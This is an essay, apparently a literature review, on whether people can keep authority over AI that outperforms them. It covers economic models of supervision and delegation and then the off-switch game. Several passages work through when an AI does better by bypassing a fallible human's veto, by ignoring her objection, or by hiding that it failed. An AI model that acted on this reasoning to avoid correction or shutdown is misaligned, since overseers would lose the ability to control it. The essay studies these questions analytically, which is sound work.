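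Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg (2004), in *Inequality and the Organization of Knowledge*, give a simple version of the model. They rank people on a single scale of knowledge, so that a more knowledgeable person can solve everything a less knowledgeable one can, and more. Each worker takes on one problem per period. Let *z* be the share of problems a worker can solve, and *h* the fraction of the solver's time that each question takes, whether or not she knows the answer. A team of *n* workers asks *n*(1 − *z*) questions, so the solver is fully occupied when

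*h × n × (1 − z) = 1*, which gives *n = 1 / (h(1 − z))*

Suppose each question takes a tenth of the solver's time and workers solve 80% of their problems. A worker then asks a question one time in five and uses 2% of the solver's time, so one solver can support 50 workers. If the workers could solve 90%, she could support 100.

Now suppose the solver herself can solve 95% of problems. The 50 workers would solve 40 problems per period on their own and 47.5 with her help. She therefore adds 7.5 solutions as a supervisor, compared with an average of 0.95 if she took on a problem of her own. Her extra knowledge is more useful in the supervisor's job because she can apply it to every problem that stumps the 50 workers.

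This also determines who has the comparative advantage in supervising. Suppose a team's workers solve only half their problems, so one solver can support 20 workers. We can then compare an AI that solves 95% of problems with a person who solves 80%.

| | Solutions when working alone | Solutions added as solver for 20 workers | Own solutions given up per solution added |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.95 | 9 | 0.106 |
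| Person | 0.80 | 6 | 0.133 |

The AI is about 19% better than the person at routine work but 50% better at supervising, so it has the comparative advantage in supervising. This doesn't depend on these numbers. A solver who can solve a share *s* of problems adds *n(s − z)* solutions by supervising and gives up *s*, so she gains *n(1 − z/s)* for each solution she gives up. That figure rises with *s*, so whoever knows more always has the comparative advantage in supervising those who know less.

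The argument for lasting human control depends on its fourth premise, that AI's lead over people is smallest in directing work, but in this model the lead is largest there.

### Putting the person on top

Suppose the employer ignores this and has the person supervise the AI. An AI that solves 95% of its problems asks for help with the other 5%, so if each question again takes a tenth of her time, she can support 200 AI workers. Putting one person in charge of that many machines looks like efficient human oversight.

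The 200 AI workers pass up ten problems per period, all from the hardest 5%. Their supervisor can solve only the easiest 80%, so she solves none of them. The team produces 190 solutions with or without her, and the firm loses the 0.8 of a solution she would have produced by working on a problem herself. The formula for team size gives the number of workers a supervisor has time for, even if she can't solve any of the problems they pass up.

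This result depends on the assumption that the AI can solve everything the person can. The first premise of the argument for lasting human control includes the same assumption. Someone who accepts it can't also claim, at least within this model, that people will supervise AI because they are useful supervisors.

### An economy with AI workers and AI solvers

*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2025) adds AI to an economy of such teams. People differ in how much they know, which employers can observe. A firm is either one party working alone or a solver with a team of workers. Firms can also rent computing power to create AI agents, which all have the same level of knowledge and perform exactly as a person with that knowledge would.

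Ide and Talamàs assume that computing power is plentiful compared with human time but scarce compared with the amount of work available. There are therefore more AI agents than people can work with, so some always work alone. This sets the rent of an agent equal to what it would produce alone. Because there is more work than people and machines can do, everyone has a job.

The effects depend on how much the AI knows and whether it is autonomous. Basic AI knows about as much as someone who would have been a worker before AI arrived, and advanced AI about as much as someone who would have been a solver. Non-autonomous AI can only advise, while autonomous AI can also take on problems itself.

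Basic autonomous AI provides cheap workers that need solvers, so the most knowledgeable human workers become solvers. The best human solvers leave their human teams to supervise AI, so the remaining human workers get less knowledgeable supervisors and solve fewer problems. Ide and Talamàs see signs of this in investment banking, where junior analysts have become more distant from senior partners as AI has taken over tasks that once involved the juniors.

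Advanced autonomous AI provides cheap solvers instead. The least knowledgeable human solvers move down into routine work, and the least knowledgeable workers start taking their questions to AI.

| | Basic autonomous AI | Advanced autonomous AI | Non-autonomous AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least knowledgeable people | Lose, unless the AI is near the top of the basic range | Gain | Gain, and by more than from autonomous AI |
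| Most knowledgeable people | Gain | Gain | May gain or lose, but do worse than with autonomous AI |

Total wages rise when autonomous AI arrives, but people who know exactly as much as the AI always lose, because it is a perfect substitute for them. Restricting AI to advice protects the least knowledgeable from competition and gives them cheap help. It also lowers total output, because some computing power then sits idle. (The non-autonomous column assumes that the AI knows enough for anyone to want its advice.)

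Some people do supervise AI in this economy, but all of them know more than the AI does. Even when the AI is advanced, the most knowledgeable people use it for routine work and handle the problems it can't solve. Ide and Talamàs prove that with autonomous AI, every human solver is at least as knowledgeable as the AI, and no human worker is more knowledgeable than it.

Their wage formula shows how quickly this group shrinks. A person who can solve a share *z* of problems and supervises AI agents that can solve a share *a* earns

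*w = (z − a) / (h(1 − a))*

A person will supervise AI only if it pays at least what she could earn by working alone. Suppose each question takes half of a supervisor's time, the value Ide and Talamàs use in their illustrations. If the AI solves 85% of problems, only people who solve at least 92% can earn enough from supervising it. If the AI solves 99%, the threshold rises to about 99.5%. If the shares of problems people can solve are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, at most 8% of people supervise AI in the first case and at most 0.5% in the second. In both cases, someone who can solve every problem still earns twice what she would alone.

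Once AI can solve everything, the most knowledgeable people lose as well. Ide and Talamàs also consider the case where computing power exceeds the work available, which leaves everyone less knowledgeable than the AI unemployed. So even the modest claim that everyone will have some work depends on AI remaining scarce, which is the second premise of the argument for lasting human control.

### When skills differ in kind

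Ranking everyone on one scale is a drastic simplification. An AI might know far more case law than a lawyer and far less about what her client will put up with. *The Turing Valley* (Ide and Talamàs, 2026) allows for this by giving each problem two dimensions. A person or AI must know enough in both to solve a problem, and the AI is stronger than people in one and weaker in the other.

If 100 problems are divided in the proportions used in one of the paper's proofs, both the person and the AI can solve 10, only the AI can solve 30, only the person can solve 20, and neither can solve the other 40. The AI is better overall, solving 40 problems to the person's 30.

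The AI tries every problem first and passes its 60 failures to people. A person can solve 20 of those 60, or 33%, and 30% of untried problems. She is therefore slightly more productive working on the AI's failures than on untried problems, even though she solves fewer problems than the AI does. Ide and Talamàs show that when computing power is plentiful, her wage in such a team equals her chance of solving a problem the AI has failed to solve.

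More surprisingly, her wage can rise when the AI improves at what she is better at. Suppose the AI learns to solve 10 of the 20 problems that only she could solve, and 25 of the 40 that neither could solve. It now passes her only 25 problems, of which she can solve 10, or 40%. She is needed for half as many problems as before, but she wastes less time on hopeless ones. If the AI had instead learned to solve those 10 but almost none of the 40, she would solve only about 20% of the problems it passed her, and she would do better to work alone.

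If a worker and an AI can always combine their strengths on a single problem, the worker's wage is certain to fall when the AI improves. Together they could already solve every problem the AI learns to solve alone, so the improvement only removes work in which the worker was useful.

Researchers often measure human usefulness by comparing how well people and AI perform together with how well AI performs alone. The example also shows how this test can mislead. In the case where the person's wage rises, the team's lead over the AI falls from 20 problems in 100 to 10, so a shrinking lead doesn't prove that human effort is becoming less valuable.

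This is the best economic case for giving the supervisor's job to someone who solves fewer problems than the AI does. It depends on there being problems that only people can solve, which were rare in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*. If the AI also overtakes people in its weaker dimension, those problems disappear and the person is again no use as a solver. The two-dimensional model therefore leads to a different conclusion from the earlier one because it doesn't assume that AI surpasses people at everything.

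### The engineers' list

Engineers were dividing work between people and machines by their strengths long before economists modelled AI. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts published a list of what each does better, and such lists became known as MABA-MABA, for "men are better at" and "machines are better at". These lists show absolute advantages, not comparative ones. A designer who followed one literally would give people no work if machines outperformed them at everything.

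Critics of the list have mostly objected to the idea that people's and machines' abilities stay the same when the two work together. Hoffman, Feltovich and colleagues (2002), in *A rose by any other name...would probably be given an acronym*, thought the list dwelt on human shortcomings and encouraged designs that merely compensated for them. Their alternative, the "Un-Fitts list", emphasises how people adapt, notice context and keep machines adjusted to the world around them. The legal scholar Meg Leta Jones (2015), in *The Ironies of Automation Law*, likewise argues that the law should treat people and machines as interdependent.

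Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, call this mistake the MABA-MABA trap. Policymakers worry about something a machine does badly, add a person who does it well, and assume they will get the best of both. For example, a self-driving car may follow a motorway perfectly but fail to recognise debris in the road. People handle debris better, so regulators might require the car to hand over control when it meets some. But a person who has not been driving can't take over safely in a fraction of a second. American regulators found 16 crashes in which Tesla's Autopilot had given up control less than one second before the first impact.

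The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 shows that an accident can be the fault of both people and machines. The staff responded to a mechanical failure with actions that uncovered the reactor core. One of their instruments showed an open valve as closed, and none showed whether water covered the core.

These cases are a problem for using comparative advantage to choose a supervisor, because the theorem takes each party's productivity as given. How well a driver deals with debris depends on what the car has left her to do in the minutes before. People who mainly monitor machines may also lose the skills they need to take over. An employer therefore can't work out who should supervise from how well the person and the machine each perform alone, which is the information both Fitts's list and the theorem use.

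Crootof and colleagues also mention a "tautological challenge," which they take from the scholar Ben Green. Regulators ask people to monitor systems that engineers designed to improve on human performance. The person who can solve 80% of problems faces the same difficulty when she supervises an AI that solves 95%.

Human supervisors can still be useful. Crootof and colleagues think regulators have had some success with railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices by regulating the person and the machine as one system. For a car, this could mean requiring an alert early enough for the driver to assess the situation before she takes over. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) similarly warns against laws that make the human a scapegoat, finding that human-in-the-loop arrangements often fail for reasons outside that person's control. But even a well-designed handover only gives a supervisor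 the chance to use the knowledge she has.

### Helping and overruling

In the economic models, supervisors help only with problems that workers have found they can't solve, and never see the rest. An AI that wrongly believed it had solved a problem, or hid that it hadn't, would have no reason to ask for help. An overseer's job is largely to find such cases, so a supervisor who only waited for questions would provide little oversight, even if she knew more than the AI.

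A solver may also have no power over the workers she helps. In *Organization and Inequality in a Knowledge Economy* (2005), Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg show that the same division of work and the same earnings could arise inside firms or through markets for consulting and referrals. The solver might be the worker's boss or a consultant the worker pays for an answer. Ide and Talamàs's non-autonomous AI is also a solver that can't give orders.

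The person with the power to overrule often knows less than the person doing the work, as when a homeowner hires a builder. Economists distinguish formal authority, the recognised right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. These models don't treat either kind of authority as separate from knowledge.

In the models, giving someone who knew less the power to overrule the AI would reduce the number of problems solved. If the person who can solve 80% of problems replaced the AI's answer with her own every time, that number would fall from 95 in 100 to 80. An employer might still want her to be able to stop the AI, because the AI might be pursuing something other than the right answer. The models leave out that possibility, since every worker in them, human or machine, tries to solve the problem in front of it and asks for help when it can't.

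## What is authority in economic theory, and can it be traded?

Some economists start from the possibility that a worker and an employer want different things, and describe several ways one party can pay another for the right to decide. If people can buy authority, perhaps they can also earn it by doing useful work, as the fifth premise of the argument for lasting human control requires.

### Agreeing to take orders

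*A Formal Theory of the Employment Relationship* (Simon, 1951) distinguishes an employment contract from a sales contract. A homeowner who pays a firm to fit a kitchen from a drawing has made a sales contract, because they have agreed in advance what the firm will do. If she hires a handyman for a week and decides each morning what he will do, she has made an employment contract.

In Simon's definition, a boss has authority over a worker when the worker lets the boss choose what the worker does. This permission covers only a certain range of actions, which Simon called the worker's "area of acceptance". A handyman, for example, will paint a fence or clear a gutter on request but may refuse to climb onto an icy roof.

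Suppose the homeowner will need either the fence or the gutter done next week, each equally likely, and won't know which until then. The right job is worth $1,000 to her and the wrong one $400. If she has to choose now, she can expect $700 worth of work on average. If she can choose next week, she gets $1,000 worth, and she can use part of the extra $300 to pay the handyman for being flexible.

The handyman risks her using this freedom at his expense. Bartling, Fehr and Schmidt describe Simon's theory as a trade-off between that risk and the value of flexibility. If the gutter were worth only $10 more to her than the fence but took him twice as long, she would still order it, because he does the extra work. He can ask for a higher wage or rule out gutters in advance.

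In this theory, then, the homeowner buys authority with wages. She doesn't have to be better than the handyman at anything, and he doesn't gain authority over her by being useful. But her authority lasts only as long as he permits it. The theory gives no reason to expect obedience from someone who could ignore her without losing anything.

### Owning the printing press

No contract covers everything that might happen. In *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, Grossman and Hart (1986) divided contractual rights into specific rights, which a contract lists, and residual rights, which cover whatever it leaves out. Suppose a publisher orders 5,000 copies of a book from a printer, and the book sells out in a week. The contract doesn't mention a second print run, so the owner of the press decides whether to print more. The publisher can offer to pay for another run, but to get the right to decide,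 she has to buy the press. Grossman and Hart define ownership as the purchase of these residual control rights.

This is a sale of authority, but it differs from Ricardo's trade, which can leave both sides with more of everything. When the publisher buys the press, the printer loses the rights she gains. He also has less reason to run the press well, because she can now claim more of the benefit. She can't promise in a contract to interfere only when it helps, because residual rights are the ones nobody could specify in advance.

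In Grossman and Hart's theory, one firm should buy another only if gaining control improves its own managers' work more than losing control harms the work of the other firm's managers. Productivity matters because control affects how much effort managers put in. The theory doesn't require working out which manager would give up less by making the decisions.

In *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, Hart and Moore (1990) reduced ownership of an asset to a single right, the right to keep others from using it. Their example is a luxury yacht with a chef, a skipper and one customer, a tycoon. At a cost of 100, the chef can learn a cuisine worth 240 to the tycoon and nothing to anyone else. The parties can't settle the terms in advance, so they will bargain over the 240 after the chef has learned the cuisine.

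If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef has to split the 240 gain from learning the cuisine with both the skipper and the tycoon. An equal split would give him 80, less than the 100 it costs him to learn, so he doesn't. If the tycoon owns it, the chef has to share only with him, because another skipper would be easy to find. The chef then gets 120 and does learn the cuisine. He would also learn it if he owned the yacht himself. But suppose the skipper can also spend 100 on learning something that adds another 240. Then the chef and the skipper both have enough reason to learn only if the tycoon owns the yacht.

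The tycoon is the best owner, even if he can't cook or sail, because nothing the other two learn has any value without him. This is the best argument in these theories for leaving people in charge of AI that outperforms them. If AI's work has value only because people want it, people are in the tycoon's position. They would lose that position if AI systems could use the work for their own purposes, just as the tycoon would no longer be indispensable if the yacht had other customers.

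Owning an asset also gives the owner some control over the people who work with it, since they want to stay on good terms with whoever can lock them out. An AI system can't run without computing power, so locking it out of its computers amounts to switching it off. Hart and Moore distinguish this kind of ownership from a claim on the profits. Smith's assumption that people own the AI and receive its profits therefore combines control with a claim on profits. A small shareholder in an AI company, for example, might collect dividends without being able to switch off its AI systems.

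### When the principal knows less than the agent

An owner can hold every right over a business and still have little influence on what it does. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) modelled how this happens by distinguishing the right to decide from actual control over decisions.

In their model, a principal hires an agent to look into several possible projects. She can carry out one or none. The projects look alike at first, and at least one would be a disaster, so neither party would choose blindly. Both investigate. The principal has probability *E* of learning what all the projects are worth, and the agent has probability *e*. Raising either probability takes effort.

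The principal's favourite project is worth *B* to her. The agent may prefer a different one, perhaps because it is easier or would help his career. His favourite is worth *αB* to her on average, so *α* measures how well his choice serves her. If *α* is 1, his favourite is as good for her as her own.

Suppose she keeps the right to decide. If she knows what the projects are worth, she picks her favourite. If only the agent knows, he recommends his own favourite, and she approves it because *αB* is better than nothing. If neither knows, they do nothing. Her expected payoff is

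*EB + (1 − E)eαB*, less the cost of her investigation.

If she gives the agent the right to decide, he picks his favourite project whenever he knows what each one is worth, and otherwise takes her advice. Her payoff is then *eαB + (1 − e)EB*, again less her costs. The table uses *B* = 100, *α* = 0.5 and *e* = 0.9, and leaves out the cost of investigating.

| | Principal usually knows (*E* = 0.9) | Principal rarely knows (*E* = 0.05) |
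|---|---|---|
| Her payoff if she keeps the right to decide | 94.5 | 47.75 |
| How often the agent's choice then prevails | 9% | 85.5% |
| Her payoff if the agent has the right to decide | 54 | 45.5 |
| What the right is worth to her | 40.5 | 2.25 |

A principal who rarely knows what the projects are worth has the same formal authority as one who usually does, but her agent has most of the real authority. Her right to decide is also worth very little, because it changes the outcome only when both parties know what the projects are worth and want different ones. Its value is *E × e × (1 − α) × B*.

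These figures hold the agent's effort fixed. In the full model, an agent who expects the principal to overrule him has less reason to investigate, so a principal who learns more gets her way more often but receives less help. Aghion and Tirole distinguish this from monitoring for offences that everyone can name in advance, such as embezzlement or tax fraud, where closer monitoring simply makes people behave better. Checking AI for known kinds of misconduct may therefore have fewer drawbacks than second-guessing its judgment.

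Opportunity cost also enters the model, but it works against human control. When the principal investigates, she gives up whatever else she could have done with her time. The more valuable her other work, the less she investigates and the more decisions the agent makes in practice. Aghion and Tirole find that a boss should take on more subordinates than would be worthwhile if their effort stayed the same, because being overloaded commits her to leaving them alone, which makes them work harder. A person who allocated her time by opportunity cost could end up approving nearly everything an AI proposed, while keeping all her formal rights.

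### What a right is worth to someone who can't judge

An ignorant principal's authority has a low value only if *α* is positive. Aghion and Tirole assume that she can safely approve whatever the agent proposes. Suppose instead that his favourite project would leave her 50 worse off, so that *α* is −0.5, and that she still knows what the projects are worth only 5% of the time. If she gives him the decision, she can expect to lose 44.5. If she keeps it and refuses everything she doesn't understand, she can expect to gain 5. The right to decide is now worth 49.5 to her, compared with 2.25 before.

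A principal who refuses everything also loses the benefit of the agent's knowledge. In a footnote, Aghion and Tirole describe a case where she can do better. One of three serious projects would harm her, and the agent can prove what each is worth. She can withhold approval until he proves that his proposal isn't the harmful one. She doesn't have to investigate, but she must be able to recognise a proof.

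The agent may prefer to keep the principal ignorant. Suppose her favourite project would give him half the benefit of his own, and he expects a 0.9 probability of finding out what the projects are worth. He then expects 90% of his own project's benefit if she knows nothing and 50% if she knows everything, so he won't give her information that would help her investigate. If he held the right to decide, he would gain by telling her, because she could advise him when his own investigation failed. Keeping authority over an agent with different aims can therefore reduce what the principal learns from him.

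*Behavioural feasible set* (2026) warns that an AI system can also gain real authority by proposing the options and framing the trade-offs between them, even if managers still approve the result.

### Giving the decision to a person or an AI

*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) adapts the model to a principal who has both a human agent and an AI. One of its examples is a long-haul truck that can drive itself. The company could let the driver overrule the system, or let the system overrule the driver, who may want to speed or go through a friend's town for lunch.

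The AI finds out what each option is worth with probability *E*, at no additional cost, and picks the one the company prefers. The driver finds out with probability *e*, which depends on her effort, and picks the one she prefers, which is worth *αB* to the company. Whichever of them lacks the final decision can advise the other. The company's payoff is

*EB + (1 − E)eαB* if the AI decides, and

*eαB + (1 − e)EB* if the driver decides.

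The driver makes less effort when the AI decides, because what she learns affects the decision only if the AI has learned nothing. Athey and colleagues call this the temptation to "fall asleep at the wheel". Letting her decide makes her more attentive, but she will decide in her own interest.

Suppose the AI knows half the time, and the company gets 100 from its own favourite option and 90 from the driver's. If being in charge raises the driver's chance of knowing from 60% to 70%, the company gets 78 with her in charge and 77 with the AI in charge, so she should decide. If it raises her chance only to 65%, the company gets 76 with her in charge, so the AI should decide.

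If *E* is at least as high as *α*, the AI should decide, however hard the driver would work. Suppose *E* is 0.6 and *α* is 0.5. With the driver in charge, the company gets 50 when she knows and an average of 60 when she relies on the AI, so it can't expect more than 60. With the AI in charge, it can expect at least 60, and more if the driver sometimes knows when the AI doesn't. If the driver has the final decision, the company does better when she knows nothing, so it has no reason to give her the decision as an incentive to learn.

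The effect on effort also means that a company can lose by adopting AI. In one example, the person's chance of knowing falls by one percentage point for each point the AI's chance rises. Suppose her favourite option is worth 90 to the company. Without AI, she always knows, so the company gets 90. If an AI that knows half the time decides, the company gets 72.5. The company does better with the AI only if the AI knows more than about 89% of the time.

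Athey and colleagues use this to distinguish four types of AI.

| | Principal wants the best AI available | Principal prefers a worse AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides | Replacement AI | Unreliable AI |
| Person decides | Augmentation AI | Antagonistic AI |

Replacement AI is reliable enough that the company aims to do without the person. Unreliable AI makes the decisions but performs worse than it technically could, so that the person keeps paying attention. Augmentation AI advises a person whose effort falls only a little as the advice improves. Antagonistic AI also advises the person, but it is biased towards options she dislikes, so that she works harder to avoid relying on it.

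In this model, the best decision-maker depends on alignment, reliability and effort, not on what the person or the AI could have produced elsewhere. Suppose the AI knows 95% of the time, but a bias reduces the average value of its choices to 60. If the driver again knows 60% of the time without the decision and 70% with it, the company gets about 60 with the AI in charge and 80 with her in charge. The driver should therefore make the decision, even though the AI is better informed.

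Both this model and Aghion and Tirole's take the company's position as principal as given, with no step for working out who should hold that position. The principal decides who gets authority before anyone starts work, and the best arrangement is the one that is best for the principal. If people are the principals of AI, these models assume human authority without explaining it. If people are the agents, they have only as much authority as the principal chooses to give them.

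Models that compare costs don't settle the matter either. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) compares the effective costs of people and AI at different positions in a hierarchy, but states that its model isn't a theory of authority transfer. There is also little evidence about how firms divide decisions between people and AI. *From Automation to Augmentation* (Espinal Maya, 2026) reviewed 120 papers relevant to designing workplaces around people and AI, and found direct evidence on decision authority in only 14. In its opening example, a firm divides tasks between workers and AI by comparative advantage, and the workers' right to override the AI is a separate feature of how the firm is organised.

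### Authority for sale

Employers buy some authority whenever they hire someone, and investors can buy much more at once by taking over a company. Suppose a company's shares trade at $50, and a bidder who thinks they would be worth $80 under better management offers $65. If enough shareholders accept, the bidder can elect a new board, which can replace the managers. The extra $15 per share is roughly what the bidder pays for control. In 1965, the legal scholar Henry Manne called this the market for corporate control and argued that it pressures managers to run companies well.

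Aghion and Tirole derive a rule for trading authority that resembles comparative advantage. A principal and an agent have many separate decisions to divide between them, and the agent will take the job only if it is attractive enough. For each decision, the principal compares what the agent would gain from having it with what she would lose by giving it up. She hands over the decisions with the highest ratios of gain to loss, and can pay a lower wage in return. An employer might let staff choose their own haircuts, which matter a lot to them and little to her, but keep control of advertising. Dornbusch and colleagues' rule for dividing goods between countries also uses a ranking by ratios and a cut-off.

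Both sides can gain from this exchange, but the ratios compare how much each decision matters to each party, not how skilled each is at making it. How often each party knows the right answer cancels out of the formula. If an AI could refuse to work and cared strongly about certain decisions, people might have to let it make those decisions to keep its services.

In *A Theory of Authority in Bilateral Contracting*, Ambec (2003) arrives at a different rule for two partners who each have private information. The partner who receives the larger share of the surplus should have the right to choose first. Applied to people and AI, this rule would give people that right only while they received the larger share.

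### Is an employer just another customer?

In 1972, the economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz argued that a firm that hires employees buys no more authority over them than a shopper has over a grocer. An employer can fire a worker or sue for breach of contract, just as a shopper can stop buying from the grocer or sue over bad food. In their view, giving an employee a new instruction is much like placing a new order at the shop.

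If they were right, useful work and authority would be more closely linked than the other theories suggest. All authority within firms would be the ability to stop trading or go to court, and anyone with something useful to sell can threaten to stop selling it.

One reply, from Hart and Moore's theory, is that an employer who fires a worker keeps the machines and can hire someone else to run them, while a shopper who stops using a grocer leaves him with his shop, stock and staff. Similarly, a subscriber who cancels an AI service leaves the system running as before, but the company that runs it can retrain it or switch it off. Baudry and Tinel also find substantial differences in case law between labour contracts and sales contracts.

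Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999), in *Informal Authority in Organizations*, go further than Hart and Moore by arguing that a boss can always overturn a subordinate's decision, so formal authority exists only at the top of an organisation. The boss can't transfer it to a subordinate by contract and can only lend it, by letting him decide and choosing not to interfere.

She doesn't interfere because she would lose his cooperation. Suppose overruling him today would gain her 40, but he would then stop showing the initiative that is worth 10 a year to her. If she values each year at 80% of the one before, the initiative she would lose from next year onwards is worth 40 to her today, which is just enough to make her keep her word. If overruling him would gain her 100 instead, she would take the decision back.

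Aghion and Tirole are less strict, since they allow an employee to hold an irrevocable contractual right to make a particular decision. They also describe an intermediate case where the agent can act without approval but the principal can stop him later at a cost. If stopping a project costs her 50, she will tolerate one that loses her 30 but stop one that loses her 200. Impeaching a president works this way, and so could a human veto over AI. As businesses came to depend more on AI, stopping it would cost more, and people would tolerate worse decisions before vetoing them.

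*Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) proposes a policy that continually adjusts how much an AI may decide as evidence about the AI comes in. This is close to a loan of authority, but only as long as people can take the authority back.

### Buying work without giving up the decision

People trade authority whenever they take a job or sell a company. Within a firm, though, it is closer to true that authority is never traded. If Baker and colleagues are right, subordinates can only borrow it.

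The fifth premise of the argument for lasting human control requires people to acquire authority as a by-product of selling their work, which is more unusual than a sale of authority. A printer can produce a publisher's books for decades without gaining any say in what she publishes. Nobody would pay for a check that could never change anything, so that part of the premise is correct. But whoever pays for the check can act on it and still keep the final decision, like the owner who hires a surveyor.

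An organisation can also divide authority into small parts. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) treats proposing, approving, stopping and redirecting something as separate permissions. A firm run largely by AI could therefore pay people to recommend a halt without letting them order one.

A freer market in authority wouldn't guarantee that people kept it, because whoever can buy authority can usually sell it too. Such a sale can be harder to reverse than trade in goods. Ricardo's England can go back to making its own wine if it still has the land and workers, but shareholders who have sold their company can't vote the next year to take it back.

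## Would a superior AI accept correction because human judgment is useful to it?

People would have less need to buy or earn authority over an AI that had its own reason to leave decisions to them. An AI that wants to serve people but isn't sure what they want could gain by letting them stop it when it is about to make a mistake. Their judgment would then be useful to it as a veto, as the argument for lasting human control requires.

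### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that is considering an action and a person who can switch the robot off. The robot moves first and has three choices. It can act immediately and bypass her, for instance by disabling the switch. It can switch itself off. Or it can tell her its plan and wait for her to either allow the action or switch the robot off.

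The robot's only goal is to do what is best for her, but it doesn't know how much the action is worth to her. Call that value *U*, and count switching off as zero. If the robot acts, it can expect the average of *U*. If it waits, and she always decides in her own interest, she will allow the action when *U* is positive and stop it when *U* is negative. The two choices are therefore worth

*E[U]* for acting, and *E[max(U, 0)]* for waiting.

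Waiting is never worse than acting or switching off, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth 2025) repeats an example from Stuart Russell, one of the inventors of the off-switch game. Rob, an AI assistant, is thinking of booking Alice an expensive hotel. As far as Rob knows, the booking is equally likely to be worth anything from −40 to 60 to her, so it is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks first, there is a 60% chance that Alice will approve, and the bookings she approves are worth 30 on average. Asking is therefore worth 18 on average, 8 more than booking without asking.

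Rob gains because Alice is more likely to say no when the booking would be bad for her. Lightning could also shut Rob down, but it is no more likely to strike when Rob is making a mistake, so Rob would gain nothing by staying exposed to it. An AI that takes its objective as given likewise gains nothing by letting a person switch it off.

This robot behaves better than the agent in Aghion and Tirole's model because it has no favourite project of its own. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare its situation to an incomplete contract. The robot can go wrong only because nobody can write down in advance what people would want in every situation.

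### When the person makes mistakes

The result depends on the person deciding well. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car knows fairly well what it should do, and the toddler can't judge whether the car is doing that, so the car shouldn't give the toddler an off switch.

A simple version of the game shows how good the person's judgment has to be. Suppose an action is worth +1 with probability *p* and −1 otherwise, and *p* is at least one half. The person gives the wrong answer with probability *ε*, whether the action is good or bad. If the AI acts, it can expect

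*p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1*

If it waits, she allows a good action with probability 1 − *ε* and a bad one with probability *ε*, so it can expect

*p(1 − ε) − (1 − p)ε = p − ε*

The AI should wait only if the human's chance of being wrong, *ε*, is smaller than 1 − *p*, the chance that the AI would be wrong to act.

| Chance that the action is good | Chance that the person errs | Value of acting | Value of waiting |
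|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.98 | 0.94 |

In the second case, 99 out of every 100 proposals are good. The person will almost certainly stop the bad one, but she will also stop about five good ones. The AI therefore serves her better by not asking, even though its goals are identical to hers. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) confirms that in the extreme case, an AI with no uncertainty never does best by deferring to a fallible person.

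This argument is about the value of information, and it differs from Ricardo's. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues liken their result to a theorem that free information can't be expected to make a decision worse. Ricardo's England can be worse at making both goods and still have something to sell, but this argument gives the AI no reason to defer to a person who errs more often than it does. It therefore depends on her absolute advantage in judgment. The game also assumes that waiting for her answer uses no resources. If waiting took time that the AI could spend on something else, this opportunity cost would make it wait less often.

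When the stakes are higher, an AI has reason to keep deferring for longer. The table assumes that a bad action does as much harm as a good one does good. With *p* at 0.99 and *ε* at 0.05, the AI should still wait if the harm would be more than about 5.2 times the benefit. A loyal AI therefore has a reason to ask before doing anything that might be disastrous, even if its judgment is better than the person's. But that reason weakens as the AI becomes more confident. If *p* rises to 0.9999, the harm has to be more than about 526 times the benefit for waiting to be the better choice.

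When an AI's mistakes would be mild, a very small human error rate is enough to make it stop deferring. Neth changes the hotel example so that the booking is worth between −10 and 90 to Alice, or 40 on average. Asking her first is worth 40.5 if her answer always reflects what she wants. If there is more than about a 1.2% chance that it doesn't, Rob should book without asking. Alice might misspeak, lie or deceive herself about what she wants, and an AI with a realistic view of people would allow for that.

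### Listening without obeying

An AI can also treat a person's answer as advice. Neth distinguishes deferring to Alice, the human (doing what she says), from hearing her answer and then deciding. Under the standard assumptions, Rob, the AI, never expects to do worse by hearing her answer, but he may then ignore it.

In the simple version, suppose the AI is 99% sure that an action is good, and a person who judges correctly 95% of the time says no. She would wrongly reject a good action in 4.95% of all cases and rightly reject a bad one in 0.95%. The AI should therefore still think the action is 84% likely to be good, and it would go ahead if it were free to choose. If it had started out only 60% sure, her objection would have lowered that to 7%, and it would have stopped. A person whose judgment is less reliable than the AI's may still be worth consulting, but that doesn't give her the power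 to veto its actions.

Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, show that an AI may bypass even a perfectly rational person if each knows something the other doesn't. In their example, a person wants an AI to delete some files. Her computer runs either an old or a new operating system, and only she knows which. The AI has code that works on only one of the two, and only the AI knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

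| | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs the old system | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs the new system | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, the person can't tell which code it has. Her best policy is then to refuse on the old system and approve on the new one, which is worth 1 on average. They do better, with an average of 1.75, if the AI asks only about the new-system code and runs the old-system code without asking, since the worst outcome of running it is a harmless failure.

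They could do better still by talking. If she told the AI which system she had, it could run the code only when the two matched, for an average of 2, and would never need her permission. But the AI could instead tell her which code it had and let her decide, which would also average 2. Garber and colleagues prove that, in general, if one party can tell the other everything it has observed, the other can make all the decisions without any loss.

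So when each side can tell the other everything, the value of information doesn't settle who should decide. If a person can explain what she knows in a few sentences, but the AI knows far more than she could take in, it favours the AI. Teaching her more won't necessarily make the AI ask her more often. In a variation with three versions of the operating system, the AI asks less often when she knows the exact version than when she knows only its first digit.

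### An AI that stays unsure

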